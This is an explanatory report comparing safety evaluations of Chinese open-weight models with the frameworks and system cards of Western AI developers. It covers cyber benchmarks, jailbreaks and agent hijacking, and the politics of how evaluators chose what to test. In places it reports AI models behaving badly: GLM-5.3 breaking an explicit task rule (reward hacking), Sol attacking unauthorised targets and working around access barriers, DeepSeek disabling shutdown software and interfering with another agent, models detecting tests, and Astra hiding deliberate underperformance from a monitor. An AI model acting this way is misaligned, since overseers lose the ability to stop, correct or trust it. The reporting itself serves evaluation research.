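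Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had kept a comparable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, saying such cyber capabilities were dangerous. A finding that a rival released them without effective protection supports that decision. Anthropic also acknowledged that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to secure their systems.

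The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3's published weights on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had first observed the same kind of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3 came out.

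Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 follows rules. In one set of tests, it explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach the right answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking a condition of the task. An operator who gives such a model access to real systems can't assume that it will respect the limits in its instructions. CAISI's published results on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't include this kind of propensity test.

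Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails the closed models also vary. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, finds a lag of six to seven months on an index of hacking ability. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, depending on the tasks. These figures are too close, and the tests too different, to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

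### Why testers get different scores for the same model

ExploitBench is public, and several groups have run it on the same models. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October. The table includes the institute's scores and some of the others from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), converted to percentages.

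| Tester | GLM-5.2 (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | GLM-5.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5 | 32.6 | 3.8 |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0 | Not rerun | 52.1 |
| CAISI | 21.4 | 38.1 | About 61 |
| AISI and CAISI together | 24 | Not given as a number | Not tested |
| Z.ai | Not published | Not published | About 54 |

In the Japanese testers' first run, GLM-5.3 appeared much worse than its predecessor. When the testers read the logs, they found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything to the grading tool, so even a working exploit would have earned no points.

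The testers then changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the tasks. Two controlled whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning while working, and the third explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. On the second run, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every task, and its score rose from 3.8% to 52.1%. GLM-5.2 gained only 3.5 points. The institute changed all three settings at once, so it can't say which raised the scores.

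CAISI had avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by using Z.ai's recommended settings, which preserve the model's reasoning. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores on other benchmarks to check that it was running the model correctly. On mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

Some of the remaining difference for GLM-5.3 comes from the number of tries. The Japanese institute gave the model one try per task, while CAISI gave it three and counted the best. A model with a 20% chance of reaching a milestone on each try has a 49% chance of reaching it at least once in three independent tries. CAISI's 61% for GLM-5.3 is therefore directly comparable with the 57% it reported for Mythos Preview in July only if Mythos Preview also had three tries.

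The way an evaluation limits effort can favour one model over another. GLM-5.3 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 to reach the first stage of a typical ExploitBench task, but it cost about half as much, $3.70 against $7.26, because its tokens are cheaper. A token limit would therefore favour Opus 4.8, and a spending limit would favour GLM-5.3. For ExploitGym, a related benchmark with 869 tasks, Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* instead describes time limits of two and six hours, adjusted for how fast each model produces text.

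Results can also depend on how evaluators access a model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on its own servers, while FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's service. Two testers may disagree about how well a model refuses because they tested different systems, or because only one tester's requests stated a criminal purpose.

All of these scores could also overstate how well the models find new flaws. ExploitBench uses known flaws, so a model may have seen the fixes or even working exploits in its training data. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that had been deliberately inserted into open-source code. Irregular reviewed the successful runs and found that code the model remembered had contributed to about 80% of them. Cutting off a model's internet access doesn't solve this problem, because the code is already in its weights.

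The Japanese institute says it tested V8 on its own. A real browser confines V8 behind other protections, so an exploit that works in the test would not by itself take over someone's computer. But GLM-5.3 did achieve arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks, which software confirmed by running the submitted code. Its 41 attempts would have cost about $680 in total.

A verified exploit is strong evidence that a model can write one, but a failure might be due to either the model or the test. The institute warns that a low score doesn't show that an open-weight model lacks an ability, because attackers can freely change the tools and instructions. The institute's first run on GLM-5.3 would have been badly misleading if nobody had read the logs.

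## How these domains compare with what Western developers test on their own models

Western developers run many similar tests, including ExploitBench, on their own models, but they use the results mainly to decide how much protection a model needs. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a safety framework that lists the dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if a model has them. Developers usually publish the detailed results for each model in its system card, a safety report released with the model.

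### The domains in the frameworks

All three companies track biological and chemical weapons, and AI research done by AI. They differ more on cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is about the company's legal obligations in places such as California and the EU, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

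Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and a combined area of AI research and misalignment. Google calls its work on manipulation exploratory. On misalignment, it asks whether a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

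Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- A model has enough access and ability that it could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
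- A model can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams.

For the last threshold, Anthropic looks for AI progress at twice the normal rate, or two years' progress in one. If the effective computing power behind AI normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. The threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

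Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company still kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability.

None of the three companies' frameworks has a category for censorship, the handling of users' data, or worse code for certain customers. Anthropic and Google say they deal with other risks elsewhere, so they may still test for these problems, but a bad result would not trigger the protections in their frameworks.

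### What a result triggers

Google tests each new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that staff have time to respond before a model reaches that level. A model that reaches the level needs safeguards, tests of those safeguards, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the weights.

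Anthropic's policy requires a model that crosses the first weapons threshold to have filters that resist jailbreaks, controls on who can bypass them, and security measures for the weights. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February. The earlier version committed the company to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't commit the company to following those recommendations by itself.

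When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. Anthropic may also argue from marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing models pose, but its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision if that argument plays a major role. A test showing that a downloadable Chinese model is both capable and easy to jailbreak could therefore make it easier for a Western developer to justify a release.

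In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if, without human guidance, it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

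OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. In one test, experts told the model to break into a widely used browser and gave it no further ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official version. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added monitoring, and at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers.

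### Astra's results in biology, AI research and control

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

In biology, OpenAI compared Astra with experts on four tests of laboratory knowledge. Astra scored above the threshold on three. One of these, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge, shows how refusals can hide what a model knows. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, or 63%, well below the threshold of 80%. But OpenAI also counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, to get an upper limit on the model's ability. There were 16 of those:

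(38 + 16) / 60 = 90%

A refusal improves a model's result in a jailbreak test, but in this capability test, OpenAI assumes that the model would have answered correctly if it had not refused. That assumption changes which side of the threshold Astra falls on.

OpenAI used five tests of AI research ability. In one, Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. This result was still below OpenAI's threshold. Another test gives a model five hours and one graphics chip to improve a small open-weight model. The test uses three such models, two of which are versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.

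The system card also has a long section on whether Astra respects limits. OpenAI took some of the hardest hacking tasks from ExploitGym and planted an easier target, which the model had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test system. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI developed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while attempting ExploitGym. In a milder test, the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message during office work. Sol looked for a way around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

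OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero failures on the planted targets don't prove that it would respect every limit in real use. In OpenAI's own test of ordinary computer work, Astra did cause unwanted outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of deliberately difficult tasks, even with the default confirmation rules.

### Jailbreaks and hijacking

None of the three companies treats jailbreaking or hijacking as a separate risk domain in its framework. Google lists resistance to jailbreaks as evidence that a model's safeguards work, and Anthropic uses jailbreak tests and bug bounties in the same way. Astra's system card covers both kinds of attack under "Robustness".

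Under Google's framework, a model below all the capability levels poses an acceptable level of severe risk, however easy it is to jailbreak. If Jack Clark of Anthropic was right that DeepSeek-R1 added no materially new national security risk, a developer using such a framework could have released R1 despite the 100% jailbreak rate Cisco measured. That rate would matter much more for a model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability.

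OpenAI runs its published jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters that protect customers. In the cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI says software attackers wrote the fixed set of prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol's low score isn't comparable with the results for DeepSeek. But it shows that the trained refusals of a leading American model can fail often when attackers design their prompts for it. CAISI's 2025 comparison could not show this, because the American models probably had their filters on.

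OpenAI also measures whether a model resists every attempt by a persistent attacker. This standard is demanding because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 61% chance of resisting 50 in a row.

Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on OpenAI's internal hijacking test, up from 96.23% for Sol. Gray Swan, a security firm, used 1,810 attacks selected from public contests and allowed 15 attempts per scenario. It estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. At Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's test, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably stronger.

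### Coverage compared

The table compares the evaluations of Chinese models discussed so far with the three companies' frameworks and Astra's system card. "Absent" means none of these sources reports a test or sets a threshold for the domain, though someone else may have tested it.

| Domain | Chinese models: security firms, companies and researchers | Chinese models: CAISI, 2025 | Chinese models: CAISI and AISI, 2026 | Western developers' own models |
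|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Partly tested | Absent | Partly tested | Tested |
| Cyberattack | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| AI research by AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Tested |
| Deception and loss of control | Partly tested | Absent | Absent | Tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly tested |
| Jailbreaks | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
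| Agent hijacking | Absent | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Censorship and state narratives | Tested | Tested | Absent | Absent |
| Handling of users' data | Tested | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sabotaged or politically triggered code | Tested | Absent | Absent | Partly tested |

**AI research and loss of control** are the largest gaps in the tests of Chinese models. CAISI measured software engineering, which AI research depends on, but did not test whether Chinese models could design or run experiments. Some of OpenAI's tests use its private code and chips. Others need little more than one graphics chip and a small model to train, so CAISI could run similar tests on Kimi or GLM.

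The UK's AISI has tested Astra, an American model, for abilities that would help it evade oversight. Astra followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. A model with this ability might be able to keep a forbidden plan out of the text that monitors read. AISI's joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

This row is marked "partly tested" because Irregular tested GLM-5.3. The firm found that the model broke an explicit rule against reproducing code from memory, but this covers much less than OpenAI's set of tests.

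**Biology.** CAISI checked whether GLM-5.2 would discuss sensitive subjects in detail, while OpenAI also measured whether Astra's answers were correct. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested a version of Astra, supplied by OpenAI, that was trained not to refuse. CAISI could make a comparable version of GLM-5.2 from its public weights to learn what an attacker could get from the model after removing its refusals.

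Private testers have closely studied censorship and data handling in Chinese models, but the Western frameworks set no threshold for either. OpenAI does test whether Astra leaks data while working as an agent, but that test covers only the model's behaviour, not how OpenAI stores users' chats or who can demand them.

**Flawed code.** OpenAI gives Astra a secret instruction to sabotage a piece of code and checks whether a monitor notices. CrowdStrike and Hirundo gave no such instruction and checked whether flaws appeared when they changed the customer's name. A model could pass either test and fail the other. Hirundo's experiment would be simple to repeat on Astra because it requires only a list of customers and a way to attack the finished apps.

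Astra's system card also covers subjects outside the table, including self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot and protection of users under 18. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models don't cover these subjects, which could matter a great deal to people who use DeepSeek's or Moonshot's apps.

### Two readings of a hacking score

In September 2025, CAISI presented DeepSeek V3.1's score of 40% on hacking exercises, compared with 74% for GPT-5, as evidence that DeepSeek lagged behind. A year later, OpenAI reported a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench and restricted the model partly because of its hacking ability.

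Both readings make sense. CAISI was comparing performance, so it treated a higher score as better. OpenAI was assessing how much damage a criminal, or the model itself, could do, so it treated a higher score as a reason for more caution. By OpenAI's standard, V3.1's low score was reassuring.

CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek had weak hacking skills and poor resistance to jailbreaks. The weak hacking skills reduce the danger from jailbreaks, but NIST announced both results together under a headline about "shortcomings and risks", so a reader might count them as two dangers.

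A high score can also be good for security, because defenders use the same skills to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them. OpenAI plans to expand access to Astra for this work. Whether these skills help defenders more than attackers depends on who gets them first.

The purpose of a test also affects which mistakes are most serious. An evaluator's settings can make a model's score artificially low, as happened at first when Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3. A ranking based on that score is unfair to the developer, while a safety finding based on it is falsely reassuring. Evaluators measuring danger should therefore try as hard as an attacker would to get the model's best performance. OpenAI describes even its own results as a lower limit.

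A score can also be too high. OpenAI believes Astra's 100% may be inflated because its training data included old flaws. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported before.

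The perfect score is also not directly comparable with CAISI's 21% for GLM-5.2 or 61% for GLM-5.3. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each task, and full marks if any of them took complete control. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts. These differences matter a lot for ranking the models, but much less for OpenAI's decision, which also rested on the attacks its experts watched Astra carry out.

### Tests of shutdown and oversight in DeepSeek

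Evaluators in Asia have run some of the tests missing from Western evaluations of Chinese models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. It ran 34 evaluations of whether an agent using the model would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

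In one test, the model was warned that it was about to be shut down, and it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it disabled the software in 2% of runs.

The drop suggests the model was not trying to keep running at all costs. Fangcun's researchers attribute the behaviour to its strong tendency to finish the job, which can override caution. An operator could prevent most of these failures with one sentence in the instructions. But 2% is still high for a control that people may need in an emergency. If an operator had to stop 1,000 agents, about 20 would disable the software meant to stop them.

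The model also stopped another agent's program to free up memory during a long task, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun found that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and would follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. AsiaOne gives no rates for these failures, so its report shows only that they can happen.

V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including those on blackmail and dangerous tools. AsiaOne reports no scores for Western models on the same tests, but the problem may not be specific to DeepSeek. In OpenAI's tests, which used different and mostly low-stakes scenarios, Sol also often worked around barriers to finish a task.

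Fangcun used DeepSeek's public API and received no money, free computing or special access from the company. It ran the tests from 4 to 25 October, but the model was released on 17 October, so the earlier runs probably used older versions.

These failures could be harder to contain in a self-hosted model. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and can stop a task automatically. Someone who downloads a model would have to build a similar system.

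### Models that recognise a test

Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to detect it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in normal use. Neo Research, a Singapore safety lab, had studied this problem a few months earlier in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The lab used fictional scenarios, originally from Anthropic, in which something threatens the model's goals or continued operation.

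*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising when they were being tested to nearly matching American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*), while Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%.

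Constantin writes that the models also adjust their behaviour when they recognise a test. Chow more cautiously reports that the lab's founder, Clement Neo, warned that test results might not reflect how a model acts after release. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To find out whether it does change, researchers could run a more realistic and a less realistic version of each scenario and compare how often the model misbehaves.

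A model that recognizes a test could also distort its capability scores by deliberately doing badly. OpenAI tested whether it could detect this in Astra. When it told the model to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result shows that it can hide deliberate errors, not that it tends to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this on its own.

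Outside testers may have an advantage with open-weight models, because they can read all of the model's written reasoning if they run DeepSeek's or Z.ai's weights themselves. Testers who use OpenAI's ordinary programming interface depend on summaries of Astra's reasoning. AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tests.

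## Why evaluators chose these domains

Western evaluators have tested Chinese models heavily for jailbreaks and censorship, but hardly at all for their ability to do AI research or escape human control. The reasons vary by evaluator. CAISI had instructions from the government, security firms had products to sell, and some tests cost far more than others.

### CAISI's instructions

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the change as a sign that the Trump administration was putting innovation first. Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

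The statement also makes it CAISI's mission to evaluate "demonstrable risks" from AI systems in general, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. For adversaries' systems, CAISI should evaluate security vulnerabilities, malign foreign influence and backdoors as well. It also has to compare American and adversary capabilities and track the adoption of foreign systems.

President Trump's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), CAISI should study frontier Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points, and publish evaluations "as appropriate". This instruction appears in the plan's section on free speech, not the one on national security. That section also says the government should buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Censorship therefore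 became a test domain partly because of an American argument about bias in AI, though CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* also interprets the instruction as a reaction to the growing popularity of Chinese models.

| What the Action Plan asks CAISI to evaluate | CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Party talking points and censorship in Chinese models | CCP narrative score |
| Security vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems | Agent hijacking and jailbreaks |
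| Backdoors and other malicious behaviour | No finding published |
| Capabilities of American and adversary systems | 13 performance benchmarks |
| Adoption of foreign systems | Downloads and queries |
| Cyber and weapons risks, in partnership with developers | Hacking skill only |

The evaluation's domains closely match the plan, and NIST stated that the evaluation was a response to it. The lack of a biology test also fits fairly well, because the plan asks CAISI to study weapons risks together with the developers, which is much easier to arrange with OpenAI or Anthropic than with DeepSeek.

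In 2026 CAISI stopped publishing CCP narrative scores and published biology results for a Chinese model for the first time. The words "as appropriate" in its instructions allow it to withhold the scores, but the instructions don't explain the change, because NIST still lists almost the same mission for the centre, with "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI". They also can't explain the work of Cisco and KELA, which jailbroke R1 six months before the plan existed.

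A change of management might partly explain the choice of domains. In April 2026 Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the same month and published results on hacking but none on political questions. The timing suggests Cairncross may have influenced the choice of tests, but Reuters doesn't report that he did. Two American models also made large advances in hacking that month, which would have drawn any evaluator's attention to cyberattacks.

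Reuters reported in October that the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House itself. By then the centre had its current name, CAISSI, which follows Trump's decision to call AI "super intelligence" (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

### Rivalry with China

When CAISI released the DeepSeek evaluation, Lutnick said it showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, according to MeriTalk, which quotes it as saying that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and warning that the measurements had known limitations.

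Two of CAISI's choices are consistent with a wish to make China look bad. American models were sure to win on the CCP narrative score, because American developers have no reason to train their models on Communist Party talking points, and CAISI published no matching test for American talking points. CAISI also compared costs, which challenged DeepSeek's best-known advantage.

CAISI's 2026 evaluations are harder to explain if its only aim was to embarrass Chinese developers. V4 Pro cost less than its closest American match in most tests, and GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. CAISI also stopped publishing the narrative scores, on which American models had easily done better.

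A measurement can be accurate even if it was made for a political purpose. If R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under one jailbreak, that result stands regardless of what Lutnick hoped to prove. But a political purpose can distort which tests evaluators choose, which models they compare, and which results they put in the headline. Hartford's critique is strongest on these choices, for example where Hartford asks why CAISI hadn't tested more open-weight models from other countries.

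The Future of Life Institute, whose interests differ from CAISI's, gave failing grades to three companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026): DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. These grades support the concern about DeepSeek but not Lutnick's conclusion that the danger comes from relying on foreign AI. The index calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

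In *Red Lines*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Remler makes nearly the opposite complaint to Hartford's: that Western researchers' "fixation on U.S. frontier systems" has exaggerated the danger from American technology and given Chinese developers "a free pass". One piece of evidence was that, as of June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications. A month later, AISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 and, with CAISI, its tests of Kimi K3. But the complaint is still evidence against rivalry as a general explanation, because if rivalry had driven the whole field, evaluators would have given Chinese models more of the demanding tests, not fewer.

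### Chinese responses

Remler's report reached Chinese readers in September 2026, when the business site Huxiu carried an abridged translation by the journal 文化纵横 (*Wenhua Zongheng*). The introduction to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) calls the report a product of "confrontational" thinking and says the security threats it describes ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. It also warns readers that the report doesn't represent objective facts.

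The introduction disputes the motives behind the report but not any particular test result. The translators did soften some findings. Remler wrote that R1 refuses harmful cyber requests at less than half the rate of GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5. The Chinese text keeps the comparison but describes the requests as ones the American side considers harmful. The editors also treated Remler's warning that China's military AI has come close to the American frontier as good news. They made it the first of four key points, under a headline saying that American hawks have admitted to losing ground on two fronts.

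The Chinese government objected in a similar way. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the US of stretching the concept of national security in its order against DeepSeek. These replies partly answer Lutnick's rhetoric, but they give a company no reason to doubt that someone could hijack its DeepSeek agent.

Chinese developers have responded more through their actions than through statements. DeepSeek published safety results in a peer-reviewed paper. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights and at first limited the model's most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

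### Cost and access

Cisco's jailbreak test of R1 cost less than $50, but finding out whether a model would really help an attacker takes far more work. Anthropic's human trial needed participants for up to two days, plus outside graders. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also lists long virology tasks that Anthropic built with three outside organisations, and a test of whether a model can help people get around the screening of DNA orders.

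Cheaper tests have mostly come first and been the most common, as we would expect if cost decides which tests people run. Security firms published jailbreaks of R1 within two weeks of its release, while none of the evaluators discussed here has reported a human uplift trial on a Chinese model. Remler writes that many of the most rigorous and expensive Western evaluations "consistently omit Chinese systems". One example, in Huxiu's translation, is a February 2026 study of AI agents and biological weapons that covered only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

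CAISI has more resources for such work than a security firm. It has access to specialists in defence, energy and health through a government taskforce that tests AI for national security risks. The taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. This access may have helped CAISI add biology that summer.

Some of the tests that Western evaluators didn't run are cheap. Fangcun, the Beijing safety group, needed only three weeks and DeepSeek's public interface to run its shutdown and oversight tests. In February 2025, Western testers could have checked whether R1 resisted shutdown for little more than a jailbreak test cost, so cost can't explain why they didn't. More likely, they saw R1 mainly as a product that people might misuse rather than as an agent that might misbehave by itself.

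Lack of access explains the choice of domains even less. With closed models, outsiders need the developer's cooperation for the most revealing tests. In the Kimi K3 assessment, for example, UK AISI and CAISI used American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, testers don't need permission and can even train the model to stop refusing requests. Access did limit the tests of Kimi K3, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights, but R1's weights have been public since the day it came out.

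### What security firms sell

The security firms mostly found problems related to the services they sell. Wiz sells cloud security and found an open DeepSeek database. NowSecure checks mobile apps and found weak encryption in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Cisco had recently bought an AI security firm, whose researchers jailbroke DeepSeek's model. Hirundo modifies AI models for customers and found a fault in Qwen3-Coder that modification could reduce.

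This pattern can arise without dishonesty, because firms use the tools and staff they already have. It could also explain some of the gaps in testing. Few companies would pay for protection against a model that speeds up AI research, so security firms have little reason to develop a test for that ability.

Some published results count against a more cynical version of this explanation, that the firms exaggerate the dangers of Chinese models to win customers. Holistic AI sells risk testing, yet its *The Chinese AI Surge* (2025) reported that a Chinese model had matched or beaten Claude and GPT in safety tests. Cisco published poor results for French and American models as well. One favourable headline is weak evidence, but it suggests that a firm can get attention with a surprising result as well as a frightening one.

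AI developers have a more direct interest, because they compete with the Chinese companies. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* responds that the alarm may be greater than the threat, because Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task. But Kimi K3 is a different and less capable model, so its failure is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3. When Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October, the model succeeded on seven of the 41 tasks. Brockman had a commercial reason to worry people about open weights, but the later evidence supported his warning.

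The Chinese technology site Leikeji applies the commercial explanation to Western developers' reports on their own models. It argues that frightening results are a form of advertising because they show customers and investors how powerful a model is, and it compares safety reports to AnTuTu, a benchmark that phone makers use to show off their phones' speed. The criticism applies to Chinese developers too, since KrASIA described cybersecurity as a new selling point for Z.ai. Commercial motives probably explain why some test results get so much publicity. They are a less convincing explanation for why developers run the tests, because the results have also led developers to delay or restrict products they could have been selling.

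### What Chinese developers publish

Outsiders have more reason to test a model if its developer publishes little about the risks. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures:

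- 31 releases (3.6%) had a published result that the researchers could match to a specific model.
- Nine of these (1.1% of all releases) had the result at or before launch.
- 813 releases (94.9%) had no safety disclosure at all.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* that the researchers counted published results on harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals and dangerous capabilities, as long as they applied to a particular version of a model. Another 16 releases got their results a median of 42 days after launch, and at most 349 days after. Of the nine documents available at launch, only three covered cyberattacks or biology. GLM-5.3's document came closest to properly assessing such capabilities.

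The percentages make the developers look somewhat more secretive than they are, because the count includes old models and every small variant. According to Remler, Alibaba's Qwen3 family alone has 32 models. A developer that carefully tested the largest of 32 and published the results would score 3% by this method. Without the same count for Google or Meta, the figures also can't show how much less Chinese companies publish than Western ones. But 93% of the reasoning models, for which testing matters most, had no published results.

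The companies may have run private tests, as China Economic Review notes. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, also tested two DeepSeek models, nine Qwen models and four GLM models in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it rated one a "controllable" risk, three low and nine medium, but anonymised most of its results. A company can't use the anonymised results to choose between DeepSeek and Qwen.

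There are signs of more openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) reported that Z.ai had begun to share more about how it assesses risk. Its reviewers also praised practices that Chinese rules require, such as reporting incidents. In September 2026 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that mentions AI systems improving themselves, deceiving evaluators and escaping from isolated test environments. Antipov points out that the framework sets no binding thresholds for the most powerful models, and that developers still don't have to test for dangerous capabilities.

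Most evaluators started with jailbreaks and censorship. If they had set out to fill the gaps in information, they would have started with biology and loss of control. The lack of information makes independent tests of Chinese models valuable, but it does not explain why evaluators chose these domains.

### Growing capability

A weak model won't be much help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, so evaluators had less reason to test Chinese models for dangerous skills while those models were far behind. The Action Plan makes a similar argument that because America leads in AI, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon have. On this view, the government can test American models first and prepare before adversaries catch up. In June 2026 David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios'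 *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

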